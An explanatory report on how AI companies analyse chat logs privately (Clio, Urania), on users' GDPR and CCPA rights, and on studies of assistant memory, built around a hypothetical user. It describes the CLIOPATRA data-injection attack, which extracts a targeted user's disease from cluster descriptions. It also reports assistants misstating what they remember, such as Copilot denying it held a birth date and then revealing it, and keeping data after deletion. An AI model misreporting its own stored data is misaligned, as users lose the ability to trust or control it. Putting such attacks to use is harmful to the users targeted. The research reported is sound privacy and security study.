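Urania summarises each conversation and computes an embedding of the summary, as Clio does, but it clusters the embeddings with a differentially private version of k-means. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops any that appear too small. For a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones.

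A final model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone, without access to the conversations or summaries, so the description can't reveal more than the noisy counts already did. The guarantee holds even if the models don't follow their privacy instructions, which isn't true of Clio. The ε for the whole system is the sum of the ε used at each stage.

Noise can also make an empty cluster look large enough to keep. Urania then assigns it random keywords and may publish a description of conversations that never took place.

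Liu and colleagues ran Urania on public chatbot conversations and compared the output with that of a simplified Clio they had written themselves, since Anthropic hasn't released its code. They measured the share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania also found:

| Setting | Total ε, adding up the stages | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | no limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
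| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low privacy setting to 300 at the high one, a severe loss of detail. Yet even at the high setting's ε, the formula puts no limit on a test with 5% false alarms. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the lost detail to their clustering method, which places some centres where there are few or no conversations, so better methods may well recover part of it.

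In one of their examples, a user asks whether the assistant speaks Russian. The simplified Clio puts the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", but Urania puts it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", which loses the reference to Russian. The word "Russian" may not have been on the keyword list. Ines's request would probably lose its detail too, since a list of 200 words covering every subject might include "nutrition" but is unlikely to have anything for a request not to mention it.

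A model that compared the two sets of descriptions chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. Liu and colleagues suspect that people would be more likely to notice the lost detail. When a model scored the descriptions separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so neither described individual conversations well.

Urania (Liu et al.) protects single conversations and leaves protection for a person's whole history as an open problem. This matters for anyone who, like Ines, has talked to an assistant many times.

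### Systems without a formal guarantee

Without differential privacy there is no mathematical limit on what a published description could reveal about someone, so researchers have to look for leaks.

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 artificial conversations, then clustered the conversations and searched the cluster descriptions for the planted strings. When the descriptions quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters containing planted strings leaked at least one. Mehta then dropped clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and removed anything that looked like an identifier, which eliminated the leaks but also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

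The first result is a good reason not to quote users, and Clio doesn't quote them. The second is less reassuring than it sounds, because the filter searched for the same kinds of string that Mehta had planted. Mehta points out that such a filter would miss anyone the text described but didn't name.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) studied an attack in which an outsider adds specially written conversations to those the system will analyse, hoping to make a published description reveal something about a particular user. They tested it on their own local copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's system. The targets were 100 artificial medical chats, mixed with real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the user's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease.

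The attack exposed the disease in up to 65% of the targeted chats, and when it gave an answer, it was almost always right. The 65% came from a copy of Clio that used open Qwen models and analysed about 1,000 chats. With Claude models, which Clio actually uses, the figure was 17%. It fell to 2% when the copy analysed 100,000 chats, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Anthropic's 2026 studies each covered about 250,000 conversations, so the success rate against them would presumably be even lower. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even 2% is a serious breach, because the attacker can be certain about those few people.

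Clio's final privacy check flagged none of the 163 clusters from which the attack had extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the best rating. Tamkin and colleagues had found no leaks when they checked the descriptions themselves, but that check didn't include any attempt to extract information.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried the attack on Urania at ε = 25, which is too high for the mathematical guarantee to mean anything in practice. The share of the attacker's answers that were correct still fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the models. So even a very weak guarantee can make a real attack much less reliable, though at ε = 50 the share was back at 100% for one set of models.

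### The dispute over the attack

Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack. They report that Anthropic questioned how feasible it was, acknowledged the risk from such attacks and described defences it was exploring, such as better filtering and restricted access.

Anthropic explained its position more fully when it published the results of the pilot with outside researchers. Its threat model, a list of the harms it wants to prevent and the attackers it expects, assumes a competent attacker who can use anything public and the most capable AI models. The harms include linking a named person to a conversation and learning a sensitive fact about them. The list doesn't include learning that some Claude users are job hunting, because that is true of millions of people and nobody can show that a particular person is one of them.

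Anthropic considers planting conversations "possible, but so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic reveals a study's dates only afterwards, so attackers wouldn't know when to act or what the researchers were asking. Their conversations would also have to be randomly selected from a very large number, form a big enough cluster and pass automatic and human review.

Anthropic also commissioned an audit from the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credits (with more on offer) and the clusters that Anthropic was about to publish. They couldn't identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description echoed some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm, since the link doesn't point to any person or small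 group, but it plans to change how it writes descriptions and to run the auditors' method on future releases.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit doesn't rule out their attack. Outside researchers, or people they know, could know a study's design while it is under way and plant conversations to fit it. Anthropic's threat model covers outsiders who plant conversations and researchers with bad intentions, but not someone who is both. Annamalai and colleagues also doubt that planting large numbers of conversations is as impractical as Anthropic assumes.

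They are right about the audit. The auditors received finished clusters, so they couldn't plant anything, and their result is evidence only about what a reader could extract from those clusters. But nobody has shown that the attack works on the real system, which has much larger samples and human review. In *Research highlight*, Desfontaines thinks that differential privacy may not be necessary for Clio in practice, partly because Anthropic probably wasn't sharing the data publicly. That reason doesn't apply to the pilot, whose clusters anyone can download. He also argues that companies that call a system privacy-preserving should say which attackers they have in mind and why they don't need a provable method. Anthropic's threat model now covers the first point.

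A successful attack on the anonymisation wouldn't help Ines. Suppose a stranger learned from a cluster description that a woman of her age with her medical history had asked an assistant not to mention her weight. Ines would have lost some of her privacy, and she still wouldn't know whether the assistant had done as she asked in March. The stranger's discovery wouldn't oblige the company to explain the calorie count to her either.

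### Whom the limits protect her from

These limits all concern what other people can learn from published results. The EDPB judges anonymity separately for each party that might hold the data. Results can be anonymous for the researchers who receive them, while the company must still treat the underlying conversations as personal data.

Differential privacy likewise covers only what a method releases. To evaluate Urania, Liu and colleagues kept a table that matched every conversation with its published description. Using the table internally did not break the privacy guarantee, though releasing it would have. A company could similarly know exactly how its assistant had treated Ines and still publish results that revealed almost nothing about her.

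The company can do this only while it still has Ines's conversations. The Board's definition of anonymisation allows a company to keep the originals, but when a company relies on its own legitimate interests to justify using people's data, immediate deletion counts in its favour. Deletion protects Ines from later leaks but also destroys the evidence she would need if she complained.

If the company still has that evidence, anonymity is no reason to withhold it from Ines. Her January request and the answers she received are information about her, and she has already seen them. Her privacy would be seriously violated only if the company published the record of 6 breaches in 40 conversations under her name. Before showing her the record, the company would need to make sure that the person asking was really Ines, and whether she has a right to see it is a legal question.

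## Who must answer to the individual user

Ines would learn what happened by seeing the record, but she may also want the company to explain why her assistant kept raising the subject, and to put it right. The question of accountability is whether anyone owes her these things.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a single person, such as a journalist, or a body such as a court. The consequences needn't be formal penalties, because Bovens wants to include ombudsmen, who in many countries can't punish anyone but are often good at getting people redress. But some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

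Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but his definition fits an AI company well enough. It implies that transparency alone isn't accountability. A company that publishes how often its assistant honours preferences has itself chosen what to report, and it isn't reporting to anyone in particular.

### Who can ask what

| Forum | What it can ask | What it gets | What it can do about it |
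|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of a usage report | Anything, but nobody has to reply | Whatever the company publishes | Criticise, or stop using the service |
| Outside researchers | Their own questions about groups of users | Categories and percentages | Publish criticism |
| A data protection regulator | Anything relevant to data protection law, including about one user | Records and explanations | Issue orders and fines |
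| Ines | Anything, but the law backs only requests about her own data | A copy of her data | Leave, complain to the regulator or sue |

Unlike ordinary readers, the researchers in Anthropic's 2026 pilot wrote their own questions, but none of those questions could be about Ines. They took part at Anthropic's invitation, but Bovens accepts that an actor can impose the obligation on itself, as with a voluntary audit, so the pilot may count as a weak form of accountability to researchers.

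A European data protection regulator can demand a company's records and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the law it enforces has no rule that an assistant must avoid a subject when a user asks it to. Ines is the person best able to judge whether "a lighter option" broke her request, and she has much less power than the regulator to get an explanation.

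### What European law gives her

If Ines lives in Portugal, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to her chats for as long as someone can connect them to her.

Article 15 entitles her to know whether the company is processing her personal data and to receive a copy, normally within a month. The copy should cover the January request, the later conversations and whatever the assistant's memory holds about her, though companies' export files may not include all of it. With a complete copy, she could count the six breaches herself. The company doesn't have to count them for her, because Article 15 gives her access only to existing data. But if a model had already labelled her March conversation as one where the assistant ignored a request, and the company stored that label with her account, the label would probably be personal data too, and she could ask for it.

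Article 16 lets Ines have inaccurate data corrected, which helps if the assistant's memory wrongly records that she likes to see calorie counts. It doesn't help if the memory correctly records that she doesn't and the assistant prints one anyway.

Article 17 lets her have data erased on certain grounds, for example when she withdraws the consent the company relied on. Erasure would be an odd remedy when the assistant has not honoured her request, as it could delete both the request and the evidence that the assistant did not follow it.

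Article 5(2) of the GDPR, labelled "accountability", makes the company responsible for following the law's basic principles and for being able to demonstrate that it does. Ines would welcome that burden of proof, but the principles are about how the company handles data. For instance, it must have a lawful basis for using the data, keep it accurate and secure, and use it only for compatible purposes. If the company needed her consent to train on her chats and she refused, it would have to be able to show that it had kept them out of the training data. But it could follow all these principles while its assistant kept mentioning calories.

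So the law helps her most with preferences she can't check herself. She can see whether an answer mentions her weight, but if one does, the law gives her little help.

### When the company can no longer find her

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, according to Recital 26, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the regulation. Information is anonymous if it doesn't relate to an identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time required and the available technology.

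GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* reproduces Article 11, which covers a company that holds personal data but no longer needs to know whose it is. The company doesn't have to keep or collect identifying information just to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it can't identify Ines, it must tell her so where possible. Her rights under Articles 15 to 20 then no longer apply, unless she supplies information that identifies her.

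If the company cuts the link between chats and accounts after 90 days, and Ines asks in July about the curry recipe from March, her rights depend on what data the company still holds.

| What the company has in July | What Ines can demand |
|---|---|
| Chats stored under her account | A copy, corrections and, on some grounds, erasure |
| Chats with no link to an account | The same, but only if she supplies enough information to find hers |
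| Only counts and descriptions of groups | Nothing, if they are truly anonymous |

If the chats were unlinked, she could quote her message about the curry and give the date. If that was enough to find the conversation, it would be hard to claim the chats were anonymous, because anyone else who had seen her message could have found the conversation the same way. But finding it wouldn't recover the other 39 conversations or the January request.

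A company can end up with only counts and descriptions by doing what the law encourages. Recital 39 of the GDPR calls for companies to store personal data for no longer than strictly necessary. A company that truly anonymises its logs for this reason loses both the ability and the duty to answer Ines. She can't insist that it should have kept her chats identifiable in case she asked, because Article 11 relieves it of that obligation. A company that anonymised its logs quickly to avoid awkward questions would look much the same from outside.

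This is a reason to check how the assistant treated Ines, or let her check, before removing the link. It isn't a good reason to keep everyone's chats indefinitely, which would expose all users to leaks for the benefit of the few who complain.

### Explaining an automated decision

European law gives people a stronger right to an explanation when a computer makes an important decision about them. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's credit standing inadequate. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-203/22 that the person must be able to understand which of their data the firm used and how, and that simply handing over an algorithm isn't enough (summarised in *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far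 different data would have changed the result.

Under the ruling, a firm that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country can't have a general rule that trade secrets always justify withholding information.

An explanation of this kind would tell Ines whether the January request was in the text the model received in March, and whether the model would have left out the calorie count if the request had been there. But she probably can't demand one. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, explains that the duty to explain falls on those who subject people to automated decision-making under Article 22 of the GDPR. That article covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal effects on someone or affect them to a similar degree. A curry recipe could hardly be called a decision about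 Ines, even if the calorie count upset her badly.

The ruling could matter if an insurer let an assistant reject her claim, or if the AI company's software closed her account with no real human involvement. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes a case in which Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber hadn't shown meaningful human intervention. A user may therefore have a better claim to an explanation when a company bans her automatically than when its assistant ignores her requests.

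### Proposed changes, and California

Access rights in the EU may soon become weaker. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. According to Mondaq, a legal publisher, one change would let companies refuse or charge for a request for data if the person "abuses" their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that companies could refuse, delay or charge for requests by claiming abuse. The analysis on Mondaq presents the change as less worrying, because the company would still have to show abuse.

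The wording matters to Ines because she would request her chats mainly to find out whether the assistant did as she asked, and a company might say that this has nothing to do with data protection. People have often used access requests to gather evidence about other matters. The netzpolitik.org article reports that six Uber drivers asked for their data to learn how the company's systems matched, paid and rated them. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber, and Ola in a similar case, to disclose some of it. A study for the European Trade Union Institute, which the article summarises, concluded that the proposed changes would make such results harder to achieve.

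National governments have since softened the proposal, agreeing their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, says a company could treat a request as excessive if the company can demonstrate "an abusive intention", such as sending many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. One sincere request from Ines should fall well short of that. She might need to ask more than once, since an instruction containing "never" can be broken at any time. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft from June, says repeated requests aren't automatically excessive, though they may indicate abusive intent.

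None of this is law yet. The European Parliament still has to agree its own position before negotiations can start, and EU leaders hope to finish by the end of 2027.

If Ines lived in California, her rights would be similar but somewhat weaker. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents find out what personal information a business covered by the Act holds about them, and have it corrected or deleted. The business normally has 45 days to respond. The Act also excludes deidentified and aggregate information, and a business doesn't have to link data back to a person to answer a request. California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, apply to significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, so they probably wouldn't cover a recipe either. Residents can sue under the Act only over certain data breaches. For anything else,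 Ines would have to rely on the state's privacy agency or attorney general.

### Identification when the company needs it

Anonymity can make it impossible for a company to answer one user, but companies don't always analyse conversations anonymously. When Anthropic used Clio for safety, it dropped the aggregation thresholds and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff could trace the results back to accounts (Tamkin et al.).

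Before the 2024 US elections, for example, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, and clustered them. Staff checked the clusters for signs of misuse. Where something seemed wrong, they often ran the analysis again on a narrower question, read a limited number of conversations and, if necessary, removed accounts. In another case, heavy traffic from several accounts led Anthropic to people reselling access to Claude. The ordinary thresholds might have hidden such a small group, as they would hide Ines's six conversations.

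A company could use much of this procedure to help users. It could find conversations in which people complain that the assistant has ignored an earlier request, trace them to accounts and offer those users an explanation. To find breaches nobody complained about, it would also have to compare each user's conversations with one another, which Clio doesn't do. That would take extra work, but the company can clearly identify the accounts.

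Employers can also learn things that Anthropic would never reveal in its published research. Anthropic's help page *Get started with smart reports* describes a feature for organisations on the Enterprise plan. An administrator chooses a team, a period of up to 28 days and some questions. Claude reads a sample of the team's conversations, groups them by type of work and reports on costs and problems. The administrator can then open a group and see the date and a one-paragraph summary of each session. Names appear as "User" by default, but the administrator can reveal them if the organisation's owner has allowed it. The system logs each time someone does this.

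Some protections are always on. Sessions about health, religion, union activity and other sensitive subjects count only towards totals, without summaries. For personal conversations, the reports don't show names or individual sessions. If Ines planned her dinners on a work account, her employer shouldn't be able to read a summary of those chats. Anthropic also tells organisations not to use the reports to evaluate individual performance or make employment decisions. The feature is off by default, but Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend* describes a separate dashboard that shows administrators each user's usage and cost.

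The problems in these reports include "output that didn't match the ask". Suppose Ines told her assistant at work to write every client letter in Portuguese, and it kept using English. Her manager could find the problem in a report, open the sessions and, with permission, see that they were hers. Ines could reread her own chats, but she would see the analysis only if someone with access shared it with her. The log of look-ups might help her if she suspected misuse, but the help page doesn't say that employees can see it.

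### Is the difference justified?

Companies have good reason to identify people who abuse their services, because those people may harm others and won't report themselves. The GDPR's recitals partly reflect this by accepting fraud prevention and network security as legitimate reasons for a company to process personal data, within limits. By contrast, a user whose assistant mentions calories against their wishes can usually complain.

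Privacy is another reason. To check everyone's stated preferences, a company would have to keep a list of them and compare it with every later conversation. Ines's entry would record that she doesn't want to hear about her weight, a sensitive fact that a leak or a curious employee could expose. If only a few people may read raw conversations, and only when they suspect abuse, everyone else's chats are safer. Employers pay for the service and may reasonably want to know what they are getting.

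The case against is that the company identifies users when this serves the company or its business customers, but cites users' privacy when they want an answer themselves. A member of staff looks into the case of someone suspected of reselling access, while Ines may get only a success rate. El Destape, an Argentine news site, pointed out that the reporting feature for employers also raises questions about workers' privacy. Identification can also hurt innocent people, who then need someone to answer them too. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement based on clusters could catch users who had done nothing wrong, so Anthropic didn't act automatically on clusters alone.

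Privacy is a convincing reason not to let staff browse users' chats, and a fairly convincing reason not to check everybody by default. It is a much weaker reason once Ines has asked about her own conversations, because a model could compare them with her January request and show the result only to her, without any employee reading them. The company can object to the cost or say that the check would be unreliable, but it can't give protecting her privacy as its reason for refusing.

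### Waiting for a complaint

The legal rights described above mostly depend on the user asking. That works badly when users don't notice a failure or don't report it, as seems to have happened with most failures in WildChat. Bovens points out that accountability is partly preventive, because people behave differently when they expect to have to explain themselves. A company that rarely hears about a kind of failure has little reason to expect questions about it, and so has less incentive to prevent it.

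The GDPR generally requires a company to tell people about a data breach that is likely to put them at high risk, even if no one has complained. A company could adopt a similar policy for faults it finds in its own systems, such as lost memory entries, and write to everyone affected, whether or not they had noticed.

Sending notices based on a model judge's verdicts is harder to justify. If the success rate were 99.9% over 200,000 occasions, there would be 200 failures. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one good occasion in a thousand would produce about 180 correct notices and 200 mistaken ones, so more than half would be wrong. The company could have people review the flagged conversations first, but then staff would be reading the private chats of users who had never complained.

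An accurate notice could also do harm. If Ines had skimmed the curry recipe and missed the calorie count, telling her that the assistant had mentioned calories would draw her attention to what she had asked not to see. The company could avoid this by asking users beforehand whether they want to know about such failures, and in how much detail. Ines might choose to be told only that the assistant had not followed one of her requests, with a link she could open to see which one.

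## What memory pages and data exports reveal

Ines can check for herself without waiting for the company to write to her. ChatGPT and Claude both have a settings page where she can read what the assistant remembers about her, and both let her download her past conversations, which European law would entitle her to anyway. The memory page and the download are both user-facing audits, meaning checks whose results go to the user concerned. She would probably look for her January request on the memory page first, because it takes a minute to read. How much she can learn from it depends on who wrote the entries, whether they are true, what is missing and whether the assistant acts on them.

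### What ChatGPT and Claude let a user see

In April 2024, ChatGPT began keeping saved memories, a list of short notes about the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the current system in June 2026, explains that a background process now reads past chats and keeps rewriting a broader picture of the user. A note that someone is going to Singapore in July can become a note that they went. Users see a summary of this picture, and some can switch back to the old list.

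Claude stores its memory as separate topics and adds to them during a chat. The table compares the controls described in two help pages, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| What the page shows | A summary, which may omit details | A list of topics to open and read |
| How to correct it | Type a correction or highlight the text | Edit the topic, or tell Claude in a chat |
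| What deleting a chat leaves behind | Any memory saved separately from it | Any memory that came from it |
| What shaped an answer | A list of sources, which may be incomplete | Links to earlier chats that Claude referred to |

ChatGPT's summary page also has a "Don't mention this again" option, which seems to fit Ines's request. *Dreaming* gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of a preference that memory should carry forward. But OpenAI promises only that the option will reduce future references to the information, and Ines asked for none. The option also works only on information shown on the page, so if the summary doesn't mention her weight, she has to type the request instead.

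Deleting information is harder than correcting it. To remove something from ChatGPT's memory, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up and any copies in files or connected apps. If Ines did this to make ChatGPT forget her weight, she might delete the January chat, which also contains her request that ChatGPT not mention it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit what their assistants remember about health. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save health details unless the user explicitly asks. Claude doesn't store health topics by default. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude will take into account in meal plans only if the user has turned on memory for sensitive topics. With that setting on, Claude shows a notice whenever it saves a sensitive topic.

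Claude remembers communication preferences but not health information, and a request never to mention someone's weight could count as either. If Claude treated Ines's request as health information, it wouldn't save it. Claude tells users the first time it declines to save something sensitive, so she might learn of the problem. But if she turned the setting on in March, Claude wouldn't go back and save her request from January.

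ChatGPT's list of sources is the most useful of these features for tracing a breach. If ChatGPT printed the calorie count under the curry recipe and listed the January chat as a source, Ines's request probably reached the model, which failed to act on it. If the list didn't include that chat, the request may never have reached the model, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor behind an answer. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that the feature arrived with the model GPT-5.5 Instant, so it presumably doesn't appear under older answers.

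### Who wrote the entries

ChatGPT usually saves the entries on a user's memory page without an explicit request. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved. The memories came from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their own data from OpenAI and donated it to the researchers. The files recorded each time ChatGPT saved a memory, so the researchers could look up the message that had prompted it. Only 84 of those messages, or 4%, explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, save or forget something.

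Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, ran a similar analysis on 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who had donated their exports in February 2026. They searched for requests in several languages and allowed for misspellings. ChatGPT had made 95% of the updates without an explicit request. The two studies found closely matching rates among users in very different places, which is good evidence that saved memories normally worked this way. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in *Dreaming* that saved memories relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something.

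But both teams looked for particular words. "Never bring up calories or my weight" contains none of the terms that Dash and colleagues list, so they would have counted Ines's request among the 96%, even though she obviously wanted it to last. The share of memories that users would have wanted ChatGPT to save is therefore probably well above 4% or 5%, though neither study shows how far above.

Users may not notice when ChatGPT saves a memory. It sometimes displays a "memory updated" notice, but when Zaman and Hoque tried it themselves, the notice didn't appear every time. Users may first learn that an entry exists from the memory page.

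OpenAI's rule about health details seems to have worked poorly. Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of participants. That figure is rough, because the model they used to label personal data agreed with human labellers only 74% of the time. Still, Ines could well find a note about her weight that she never asked ChatGPT to keep.

Both studies cover the older saved memories. In the current system, the background process writes the summary, so explicit requests presumably account for even less of it.

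### Whether the entries are true

Who wrote a memory matters less if the memory is accurate. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each memory with what the user had written and with ChatGPT's earlier memories of that user. It rated 77% of the memories as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 of these ratings and agreed with about 94%.

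One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved the memory "User likes Nirvana." The judge called this weakly supported. The memory is probably correct, since people rarely ask for bands similar to one they dislike, but the user could have been choosing music for someone else's party.

Some of the memories in the lowest group were probably also true. One user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. The judge wasn't given the file, so it found no support for the name. The judge could also rate a false memory too highly, because it was given ChatGPT's earlier memories and an early mistake could make a later one look well supported. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, as the average rating was 4.25 out of 5 when the judge had those memories and 4.11 when it had only the user's messages from the same conversation.

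The 65 participants who had any memories averaged about 32 each, so a page of that size would contain about three entries with little or no support, which could be harmful. Another participant asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT saved that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. Suppose Ines asked for light suppers during a hot week and her assistant saved "is trying to lose weight". That entry would make the assistant more likely to raise the subject she had ruled out.

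Memory pages are probably most useful for finding false entries. Ines would notice the mistake as soon as she opened the page, and she could correct it immediately. The judge could check only whether a memory matched what a user had typed, while Ines knows whether it was true and whether it still is.

### What the page leaves out

Ines can correct only the entries she can see. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested how much the memory pages of five assistants leave out. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, such as a diet, a medical condition and a passport number, and chose unusual details that an assistant would be unlikely to guess. In June and July 2026 they worked these details into ordinary conversations on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion app.

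They then deleted the chats but left the memory in place. To look for the attributes, they read the memory page, asked general questions such as "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each attribute by name. The table shows how many of the 83 attributes each method found.

| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 |
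| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 |

On average, direct questions recovered about twice as many of the attributes as the memory page showed, a gap of 21 percentage points. The gap was 35 points for Copilot, 31 for ChatGPT, 30 for Gemini, 10 for Replika and zero for Claude. Copilot and Gemini showed none of the attributes on a memory page, so their gaps equal the full share that direct questions recovered.

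Claude's page listed as many attributes as the direct questions revealed, but it left some out. The three methods together found 26 attributes, five of which appeared in Claude's answers but not on the page.

In a second version of the experiment, the invented users gave the assistants stronger cues by pasting in text that contained the details along with phrases such as "remember this". Copilot's page then showed about 40% of the attributes, but Gemini's still showed none, and the average gap rose to 25.5 points.

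Asking the assistant what it remembers, as OpenAI suggests, isn't a reliable way around the problem. For ChatGPT, a general question revealed fewer attributes than the memory page did. For Claude, it revealed only 5, while the page showed 21. A more thorough prompt may help. Anthropic suggests that people moving their memories to Claude ask their old assistant to list every stored memory and anything else it has learned from past conversations. But assistants can give wrong answers about their own memory. Copilot told Jarin and colleagues that it didn't have one user's date of birth, then revealed it when prompted differently.

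So if Ines doesn't find her request on the page, the assistant may still have it. She could ask, "What did I tell you about calories?" If it repeated her request accurately, she would know it had the information, but if it said it remembered nothing, she couldn't be sure.

Jarin and colleagues also deleted all the chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked their direct questions again. ChatGPT gave the right detail in 27% of its answers, compared with 35% before deletion. Copilot's rate barely changed, from 25% to 24%. Claude's fell from 10% to under 1%, and Gemini's from 10% to zero. Replika still gave the right detail in 13% of its answers after deletion.

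There are reasons to treat these worrying results carefully. OpenAI says deletions can take time to take effect, and it allows up to 30 days to delete what ChatGPT has learned from past chats after a user turns that feature off. Some of the information may still have been in the process of being deleted after 48 hours. A few correct answers could also have been lucky guesses, because it is easier to choose an unusual medical condition than an unusual relationship status. Copilot's results also varied widely. In the version with pasted text, deletion cut its figure from 33% to 2%.

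The exact figures come from only two invented people, both on free accounts, so they shouldn't be used to rank the products. Other histories or paid accounts might give a different order. Whatever the ranking, an assistant can repeat things about a user that its memory page doesn't show, and OpenAI says its summary doesn't include everything.

### Stored but not used

Even a complete and accurate memory page wouldn't show whether the assistant acts on what it has stored. *Know It, Act on It* tested recall and behaviour separately for the same preference. For an invented user with a pollen allergy, the recall test was the question "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The behaviour test, in a separate session, was a request for something like a location and packing list for a spring picnic, with no mention of the allergy. A model judge compared the answer to that request with one the answering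 model had written without any memory of the user. The system passed only if its answer took better account of the allergy.

The study's main measure, the utilization rate, is the share of remembered preferences that a system also acted on:

utilization rate = preferences remembered and acted on ÷ all preferences remembered.

If a system can recall 80 out of 100 preferences and acts on 40 of those 80, its utilization rate is 50%. A preference that it satisfies but can't recall isn't counted in the 40 or the 80.

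The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the full conversation history, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it remembered. The worst, GPT-4o-mini with the full history, acted on 16.3%. These are averages over preferences that users had stated outright, mentioned in passing or only implied.

Ines stated her preference outright. GPT-4o recalled 99% of such preferences when asked, but acted on only 38% of the ones it recalled. If Ines had asked GPT-4o whether it remembered her request, it would almost certainly have said yes, and that answer would have been a poor guide to whether it would follow the request. Claude 4.6 Sonnet did much better, acting on 75% to 88% of these preferences, depending on the subject.

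The gap exists partly because a question about a preference helps a system find it, while an ordinary request may not. The researchers studied 722 cases in which GPT-4o-mini, using a memory system called Mem0 that extracts facts from conversations, recalled a preference but did not act on it. First they gave the model the conversation in which the user had revealed the preference. If it still failed, they gave it the preference as a plain statement.

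In 49% of the failures involving preferences stated outright, the model succeeded when given the original conversation, so Mem0 had failed to retrieve it. In another 35% the model needed a plain statement of the preference, and in the remaining 16% or so it failed even with that. Ines could run into the retrieval problem whenever she asks for a curry recipe, because her message doesn't mention calories and a search for related memories may miss the one about them. If she asked, "Do you remember what I said about calories?", the same search would probably find it.

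The newer models in the study showed no particular weakness on health preferences, such as Ines's. Claude 4.6 Sonnet acted on 71% of the health preferences it remembered, as high a rate as for any other subject, and Gemini 3.1 Flash did slightly better on health than overall. GPT-4o, by contrast, acted on about 15% of the health preferences it remembered, compared with 32% of all preferences. Health also had the lowest average utilization rate across the 16 systems, but 13 of them used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the average mostly reflects that model's weaknesses.

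In the PairPref test, newer models usually used the preferences they were given, but they didn't have to retrieve them first. A current assistant could therefore still have Ines's request stored and fail to find it when she asks about dinner.

The rates also can't be applied directly to Ines. Most of these preferences required the assistant to do something, such as suggest an indoor activity to someone with hay fever, whereas a request to leave something out is easier to honour by chance.

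### What her exported conversations add

Suppose Ines opens her memory page and reads "does not want calories mentioned". The entry shows that the assistant stored at least part of her request, though it left out her weight, an omission she should correct. It doesn't show whether the assistant honoured her request on any of the 40 occasions, because the same entry could be there even if the assistant had broken it every time.

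The entry may also not show when the assistant stored it. Without a date, an entry stored only after she complained in the spring would look the same as one stored in January. OpenAI offers a version history for saved memories, but only on some plans and platforms.

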